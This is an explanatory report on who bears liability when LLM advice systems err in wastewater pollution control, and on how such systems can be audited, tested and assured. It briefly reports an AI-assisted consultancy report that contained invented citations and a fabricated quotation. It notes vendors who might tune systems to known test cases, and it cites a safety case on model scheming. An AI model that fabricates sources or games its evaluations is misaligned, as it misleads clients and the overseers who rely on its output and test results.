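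The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a professional body that does not issue licences, holds that merely reviewing and correcting documents after someone else has prepared them is not responsible charge. An engineer who reads and seals a finished AI draft would struggle to meet that standard. The engineer should at least choose the method, the data and the assumptions before the software writes anything.

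NSPE's ethics board has applied the idea of responsible charge to AI in a hypothetical case, number 24-02. An engineer used AI-assisted software to prepare designs for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of the software.

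A licensing board can discipline an engineer for sealing work without proper control even if no harm results. To win damages, the plant would have to prove that the engineer fell below the standard of a reasonably competent engineer and that this caused the loss. A record of independent calculations would be a good defence. A manual that told operators to clean the sensor before lowering the set-point would also be one, since the operator would then have ignored the engineer's instructions.

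### The consultant

If a consultant passed on wrong advice from an LLM, the plant's operator could claim that the consultant had broken the contract or failed to use reasonable skill. Using an LLM would not be a defence, because the operator paid for the consultant's judgement.

In 2025, Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government for a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o. The firm did not say that AI had caused the errors, and the government department said that the recommendations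 had not changed.

The case shows that a client can get money back for unreliable work even when the main conclusions still hold, but it sets no legal precedent because the parties settled without a court ruling. A refund does little for a client who has acted on the advice. If a consultant charged the plant $20,000 for the aeration study, even a full refund would cover less than a tenth of the maximum penalty.

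To recover more, the plant would have to prove that the bad advice caused its loss. The consultant could answer that the plant never supplied the maintenance log, or that the contract made the plant responsible for the sensors. In some places, a court may also refuse to let the plant pass on to the consultant a penalty imposed for the plant's own breach.

### The software vendor's disclaimers

A plant that sues its software vendor will usually have to rely on the contract, which the vendor probably wrote. Vendors commonly offer software "as is", require the customer to check its output, and cap their liability at the past year's fees. In its December 2024 terms of use, for example, OpenAI tells users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. A plant that pays $12,000 a year under such a cap can recover at most $12,000, however large the penalty.

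American plants have trouble avoiding the cap by suing for negligence, because many states bar negligence claims for purely financial losses between businesses that have a contract. A plant would have a better case if the vendor had made a specific false promise, for example that the software always checks for sensor faults before recommending a set-point. Buyers should therefore keep the sales material and get the important promises written into the contract.

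Disclaimers and liability caps in a contract are weaker against people who never signed it, such as a resident who falls ill after swimming in a river the plant polluted. New EU rules on defective products will soon make it easier for such a resident to claim compensation.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national legislation. The 1985 directive, which left the status of software unclear, still applies to older products.

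Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used professionally. The table applies these rules to the discharge.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A swimmer's illness | Yes | It is a personal injury |
| Ornamental fish in a resident's pond | Yes | They are private property |
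| Stock of a commercial fish farm | No | The farm uses the fish only for business |
| Wild fish in the river | Usually no | They normally belong to nobody |
| The plant's penalty and lost income | No | The plant is a company and the loss is financial |

Harm to nature alone can therefore fall outside the directive, even if the software was clearly defective. The EU's 2004 Environmental Liability Directive fills part of this gap by letting authorities require a polluter to repair significant damage to water, land or protected species. But it is aimed at the business running the polluting activity, which here is the plant, not the vendor.

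The swimmer would have to prove that the software was defective, that they fell ill and that the defect caused the illness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the prompt, the retrieved passages and the test results. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume a defect unless the vendor proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the swimmer shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

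The vendor could argue that wrong advice is not a defective product. Under the directive, software is a product but information is not. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

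Unlike a newspaper, an advice system produces its answer from the plant's data and the operator's question. If it ignored a sensor warning in that data, the error looks more like a malfunction than a misprint. The new directive names AI systems as software that can cause damage when it runs, which also favours the swimmer. Courts will still have to decide what counts as software and what counts as information.

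Other defences are weaker. A warning to check every answer does not make a defective product safe. The assessment of whether a product is defective must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including mistakes from a lack of concentration, so a vendor may have to expect some automation bias. The vendor also cannot reduce what it owes the swimmer by blaming the operator for the dirty sensor, although national law may let it recover some of the money from the plant. It can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence.

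A company that builds an advice system for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Veolia built its general assistant in-house. If a new system built the same way caused an injury, Veolia could not blame an outside vendor.

### The model developer

The developer of the underlying LLM could also be liable, because the directive makes the manufacturer of a component liable if the component caused the finished product to be defective. The injured person could then claim the full amount from either the vendor or the developer.

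It would be harder to prove that the model was at fault than that the whole system was. The model's developer is not liable if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. If the vendor's software never gave the model the maintenance log, the model had no information that the sensor was dirty. The developer would have a weaker defence if the log was in the prompt and the model misread it. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the exact prompt and the model version.

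The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model to promote its paid services might not qualify for this exemption, since the supply could still be commercial. A vendor that builds an exempt model into a paid product is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. These rules affect plants and vendors that choose freely available models to keep their data in-house.

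US courts have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law. A plant would also struggle to sue a developer it has no contract with, particularly for a financial loss.

### Whether the EU AI Act treats the advice as high-risk

The EU AI Act regulates how companies develop and use AI. It does not itself compensate victims, but it can affect their claims because the Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred. The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems.

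Annex III of the Act includes safety components used in running the water supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this to include wastewater collection and treatment if that work is an essential part of the organisation's general activities. The organisation's member state must also have designated it as critical. The software must have a direct protective function, so tools that only inform people or improve efficiency do not qualify.

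| System | High-risk in this category? |
|---|---|
| Energy adviser at a city sewage works designated as critical | Probably not, because its purpose is efficiency |
| Software at the same works that predicts overflows affecting drinking water | Yes |
| Overflow predictor at a sewage works not designated as critical | No |
| Adviser for a food factory's own treatment tanks | Almost certainly not, because treatment is not the factory's main business |

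The adviser in the ammonium example would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk category, but the boundary is unclear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists software that detects anomalies in electricity grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. A water company whose advice system warns of faulty sensors could find support for either classification.

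The definition has also changed since the draft guidelines appeared on 19 May 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" people or property. Under its preamble, tools intended solely to assist users or optimise performance do not have a safety function. But a claimant could argue under the second half of the definition that bad advice endangers people whatever the tool's purpose. The final guidelines should settle this.

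The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Safety components of products covered by Annex I have until 2 August 2028. A type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Vendors of water software thus have an incentive to launch early and change little, even though the language models in their products go out of date within months.

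Plants using any AI system must also take measures to help their staff understand it, though they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level of understanding.

### The regulator

The regulator has no general duty to pay for the plant's mistake. If it uses an AI tool's output to accuse the plant of a breach, it must still prove the breach and, in the United States, give reasons for its decision that a court can review. The plant can defend itself by showing that the tool used the wrong limit or sample.

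The regulator's own permit can also be wrong. Suppose the agency in the river example issues the permit with the old limit of 5.0 mg/L instead of 3.2 mg/L, and the plant discharges 4.8 mg/L. A plant that complies with its permit is generally treated as complying with the Clean Water Act, apart from certain standards for toxic pollutants. The plant has therefore broken no rule, although its discharge contains 50% more ammonium than the correct limit allows.

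Residents could challenge the permit when the agency issues it, or ask the agency to revise it later. Winning damages would be much harder. The US government accepts liability for some negligence by its employees, but not for decisions that involve policy discretion, and many states have similar protections. A resident would need to show that the official broke a specific mandatory duty, rather than made a poor judgement, and would also have to prove a personal loss.

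### Is there an accountability gap?

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers cannot fully predict what they will do, and their users have even less control, so it seems unfair to blame either. LLMs fit this description well, since nobody at the vendor chose the figure of 1.2 mg/L and the operator could not see how the model arrived at it.

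The usual view in pollution control is that the permit holder is always liable, and for permit breaches this is largely right. Strict liability does not depend on whether anyone could have predicted the model's output, so the authority can impose a penalty without deciding who was to blame. The rule also gives the plant a strong reason to check the advice. This is sensible in the ammonium example, because only the plant could have cleaned the sensor.

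Leaving most of the liability with the plant makes less sense when the fault is in the software. Suppose an update causes the same error at 200 plants, and each loses $50,000. If the vendor's liability is capped at $12,000 per plant, it pays at most $2.4 million of the $10 million total. Each plant sees only its own incident, while the vendor could have noticed the pattern after the first few. The permit holders are still liable for the pollution, but the vendor is best placed to prevent it and the cap gives it less reason to do so.

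The reply also leaves out what happens inside the plant. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. An operator who had ten minutes to judge the advice and no access to the maintenance log could become one. The company pays the penalty, but the operator may lose a job or a licence because managers decided to buy the software and cut the time for checking its advice.

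A permit holder is not liable when it complies with a limit that is wrong. If an AI draft leads an agency to set the limit too high, it is possible that no one will owe a penalty or compensation for the damage. This is the clearest accountability gap of the three, and better contracts between plants and vendors cannot close it.

Contracts can reduce the other two. A plant could ask for a higher liability cap for severe errors, quick warning when the vendor finds a fault at another plant, and access to the prompts and model versions used to produce past advice. Small plants may have too little bargaining power to get these terms alone, but they might get them by buying as a group. Managers can protect operators by giving them written permission to refuse the advice.

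## Independent checks: the Gujarat pollution-audit experiment and the assurance of AI advice

A better contract with a vendor helps a plant only if somebody can test the advice system and report honestly how often it is wrong. Pollution regulators have faced this problem with the auditors who measure factory emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that changed who chose and paid those auditors.

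### When the plant chose its auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose certification for filing false reports, but plants could still look for a lenient one. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

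The researchers had engineers from independent colleges repeat the measurements. The table compares the two sets of readings for dust in boiler exhaust at plants that chose their own auditors.

| Dust reading | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

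### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system, and the other 233 had new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- The colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

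Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution when the plant did not pay them. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

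About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% cut. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the board enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases up to one and a half times the limit.

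The average effect depends partly on a few extreme plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, so the bonus probably helped. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if auditors could still take bribes or skip measurements without anyone checking.

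3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment and forbid auditors to check their own earlier work. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and let a plant commission an audit itself. In Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), experts say the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

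### Who tests AI advice now

Most advice systems for pollution control lack even the outside auditors that Gujarat had before its reform. The developers of Chat-ISV, Emission-GPT and the IJmuiden prototype ran their own evaluations, and Veolia is the only source of information on Talk to My Plant.

Outside testing is more common for the general models that these systems run on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people test leading models full-time for specialist organisations and government institutes. Philanthropy and payments from AI companies generally fund this work. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, so testers who want access to future models have a reason to soften their criticism. The tests also concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they provide little evidence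 about advice on ammonium.

Regulation has not solved the problem either. Under the EU AI Act, the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The EU's Digital Services Act requires outside audits of the largest online platforms, but the platform appoints the auditor. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether an accounting firm would readily publish a negative report on a platform whose accounts it also audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the Gujarat experiment to argue that the audited company should neither choose nor pay its AI auditor. It also criticises an audit of Pymetrics in which the company helped frame the questions.

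A public body could appoint the auditors instead. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that this would reduce conflicts of interest but cause delays, and warns that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public authority would. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay for the audits, but think there is too little evidence to recommend any one of these.

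### Where the comparison with Gujarat fails

A Gujarat plant wanted a clean report whether or not it was true. The vendor of an AI advice system is in the same position. A plant that buys the system has good reason to want the truth, because it is liable for what happens when it follows the advice. A test that the buyer commissions is therefore more credible than one the vendor commissions, though that credibility is weaker if the buyer has already announced how much money the system will save.

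The Gujarat auditors also had a standard way to measure pollution and a fixed limit to compare it with. A tester of AI advice needs to know the right answer, and experts may disagree about it, as the four who rated Chat-ISV did. The repeat check is easier for AI advice in one respect, because a second tester can put the same question to the same version of the system, whereas a factory's wastewater changes from day to day. But Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

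The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and audits of AI advice is the penalty. In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution because the board punished the worst plants. No authority fines a vendor when 3% of its system's answers contain a severe error, so an accurate report will improve the advice only if buyers act on it, for instance by refusing to renew the contract.

Repeat measurement is the easiest of the reforms to copy. Whoever pays for the test could have an independent expert rescore a random fifth of the answers without seeing the original scores, and tie part of the tester's fee to how closely the two sets of scores agree.

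### From permitted use to withdrawal

Assurance is the set of tests, records, independent checks and arguments that justify relying on a system for a stated use. For the system that advises on oxygen at the wastewater plant, assurance starts with writing down that use. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a test framework from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, distinguishes three levels of authority. At the lowest, the system may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling someone. At the next, it may propose limited changes for a person to approve, and at the highest, it may act within fixed bounds. The plant might choose the middle level and let the system propose oxygen concentrations between 1.2 and 2.5 mg/L, but not while the ammonium sensor is out of service.

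The plant's engineers then write test cases from its own records, covering conditions such as cold mornings, storms and a fouled sensor. In some cases, the right answer should be to change nothing. Otherwise, a system that always recommends a change will look better than it is. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) includes such cases in a test on a simulated chemical plant. In five of its 13 scenarios, the existing controls are sufficient for 48 hours without intervention.

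Misra and colleagues score the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, since a system can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous. An action must pass every check on evidence, hazards, authority, procedure and physical consequences. If it fails one, it gets no score, so good writing cannot make up for a forbidden action. They also count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers. For the fouled sensor, "clean the probe before changing anything" would pass and "lower oxygen to 1.2" would fail. The first release covers only a reactor and a distillation column, and the developers say a pass does not authorise anyone to use a system at a real plant.

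**Silent running.** Next, the system receives live data and writes advice that the operators do not see. Engineers compare the advice with what the operators did and what happened to the ammonium. This can reveal problems that prepared cases miss, such as a data feed that drops out every Sunday. When the advice differs from what the operators did, the run cannot show what would have happened if they had followed it, so the engineers need a simulator or their own judgement. The run should include a winter, when nitrifying bacteria work more slowly.

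The plant could introduce the model in stages, beginning with one treatment line on weekday mornings, when an engineer is present. It should decide beforehand what would justify adding the other lines and the night shift. Otherwise, a few good weeks may persuade managers to add them.

For each piece of advice, the plant should log the question, the sensor readings, the retrieved passages, the model version, the answer and what the operator did. Asking the same question again after an incident can't replace this record, because the model may give a different answer.

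A new model can be better on average but worse at recognising fouled sensors, so the plant should retest it on the local cases after every update. Some providers change a model without telling customers, and running the same 50 questions every week would help to detect this. The plant should also keep some other cases secret so that the vendor cannot tune the system to them.

Operators should report severe errors that they caught as well as those that caused a breach, and the vendor should warn other customers. The plant should also decide in advance when it will switch the system off. Suppose earlier tests indicated that at most 1% of answers contain a severe error, and operators then find three in the first 50. If the true rate were 1%, three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the plant should stop using the system until someone has found the cause. To do this, its operators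 must still be able to run the plant without the system.

### Which steps the rules require

Little of this is compulsory for the oxygen adviser, which would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. From December 2027, the Act will require makers of high-risk systems to state the intended purpose, test against measures set in advance, build in automatic logging, monitor performance after sale and report serious incidents, including serious harm to the environment. They must also correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and a substantial change requires a new assessment. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires testing, monitoring and withdrawal, but only for high-impact uses by federal agencies.

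Neither set of rules requires a silent run. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST covers most of the other steps, including switching a system off. US safety rules for plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals require "management of change", a formal review before a plant alters its equipment or procedures. A wastewater plant not covered by those rules could use the same kind of review before adopting a new model version.

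### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that safety-critical industries have used such arguments, more broadly called assurance cases, for over fifty years. A safety case has to connect each test result to a claim, so readers don't have to work out what the results prove from the results alone.

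For the oxygen adviser, the main claim might be that following its advice will not push ammonium above 5 mg/L. Suppose 1% of its recommendations contain a severe error, operators miss half of those errors, and the automatic interlock that restores the air fails 2% of the time. If these failures are independent,

chance of a breach per recommendation = 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, although nobody has shown that the LLM is anywhere near that reliable. The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards are independent. If the same technician cleans the oxygen and ammonium sensors and is on leave for a month, both may become fouled. The operator then sees nothing wrong and the interlock does not respond, so a breach is far more likely than calculated. A reviewer can notice this problem if the argument is written out, and the remedy is to have two people clean the sensors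 on different schedules.

Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on releasing its Gemini 2.5 model or had written it as research. A plant's safety case should therefore state which decision it supports and who will make that decision.

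### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system passes every test. If it makes severe errors at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table's last column shows how long the tests would take in a silent run with one independent case a day.

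| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on severe errors | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 7 weeks |
| 100 | 3% | 3 months |
| 300 | 1% | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Nearly 3 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 8 years |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 2,995 as the exact number of clean tests needed to show a severe-error rate below 0.1%. If one severe error occurs in n tests, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the plant would need about 4,700 tests to show the same thing. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 by testing alone would take 30,000 clean tests, so the safety case also relies on the operator and the interlock.

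Kaur mainly argues that a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 tests in a row, but one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance. A vendor that advertises "no severe errors in 520 tests" could fairly claim a severe-error rate below about 0.6%, but not below 0.1%.

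All of this assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of safety tests with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the test questions were over three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. An engineer writing test cases in an office may supply complete data and a clear question, while an operator on a night shift may type "ammonia up again, more air?"

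The tests may also miss whole types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the number of failure types seen exactly once to calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next case will fail in a new way. The idea comes from an estimate by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 300 tests reveal four types of failure once each, the chance that the next case reveals a new type is roughly 4/300, or 1.3%. Many one-off failures are therefore a reason to keep testing, even if engineers have fixed each of them.

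### Why 400 ratings are not 400 tests

Four experts rated each of Chat-ISV's 100 answers. Four readers are more likely than one to notice an invented emission factor, but they don't increase the number of questions tested. If none of the 400 ratings had flagged a severe error, the 95% upper bound on the severe-error rate would therefore have been about 3% (3/100), not 0.75% (3/400). Between five and nine answers received a severe-error mark from at least one expert. If those marks were right, the upper bound is about 10% to 15%.

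Statisticians use a formula called the design effect to show how much information is left when ratings come in groups:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of ratings in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With four ratings per answer and the correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 found between Chat-ISV's experts, 400 ratings estimate the average score about as precisely as 120 to 150 independent ones would. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls treating repeated ratings as independent a form of "pseudoreplication" and recommends analysing results by question.

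Asking an LLM judge to score the same answer many times helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings on the main test set. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, the paper calculates that going from ten ratings to twenty would add almost nothing.

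Test cases can form groups too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the example of several questions about one passage of text. Suppose a wastewater plant produces 3,000 cases by taking 30 readings from each of 100 days. With a correlation of 0.1 within each day, these are equivalent to about 770 independent cases, so finding no errors supports an upper bound of about 0.4% on the error rate, instead of 0.1%. The calculation is only approximate for rare errors, but it shows why a year of varied days is better than a month of readings every few minutes.

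Adding more cases may hardly help if they all share something, such as one mild winter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives that when judgments are all correlated with one another, their effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.01 caps it at 100.

### What small plants and agencies can afford

If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs half an hour to prepare and mark each case, 300 cases cost $15,000 and 3,000 cost $150,000. A small plant that pays $12,000 a year for its software will not spend that much on testing it. But 200 plants with the same software could share the larger test for $750 each. A central fund could collect the money and assign the testers at random, as in Gujarat.

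Each plant would still need some cases of its own. Thirty would take about 15 hours and, even if the system made no errors on them, would rule out only error rates above about 10%. But they could show that the system misreads the plant's permit or assumes the wrong type of sensor. Misra and colleagues' framework suits this arrangement because it keeps the common scoring software separate from the files that describe each plant, though an engineer has to write and update those files. State agencies could also pool old permit files in which experts have already confirmed the correct limits.

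Many uses need much less testing. The amount should depend on how much harm an error could do, how easily someone would notice it and whether there is time to correct it.

| Use | If the advice is wrong | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a page in a pump manual | The technician sees that it is the wrong page | A short trial and a way to report errors |
| Checking whether an application includes a map | Staff or the applicant find out later | Regular samples, including applications that passed |
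| Recommending an oxygen set-point, with an interlock | Ammonium rises over several hours | Shared tests, local cases and a silent run through winter |
| Drafting a permit limit | The river may suffer for five years | A separate calculation of every limit |
| Advising during an alarm flood | The operator has minutes to notice | A full safety case, or no LLM |

For a small agency, checking every permit limit can take less time than proving that the software rarely gets one wrong. If the agency issues 100 permits a year and checking each with a separate calculation takes an hour, the checks take 100 hours a year. Preparing and marking 3,000 test cases would take 1,500 hours, and the agency might have to repeat the testing when the vendor changed the model.
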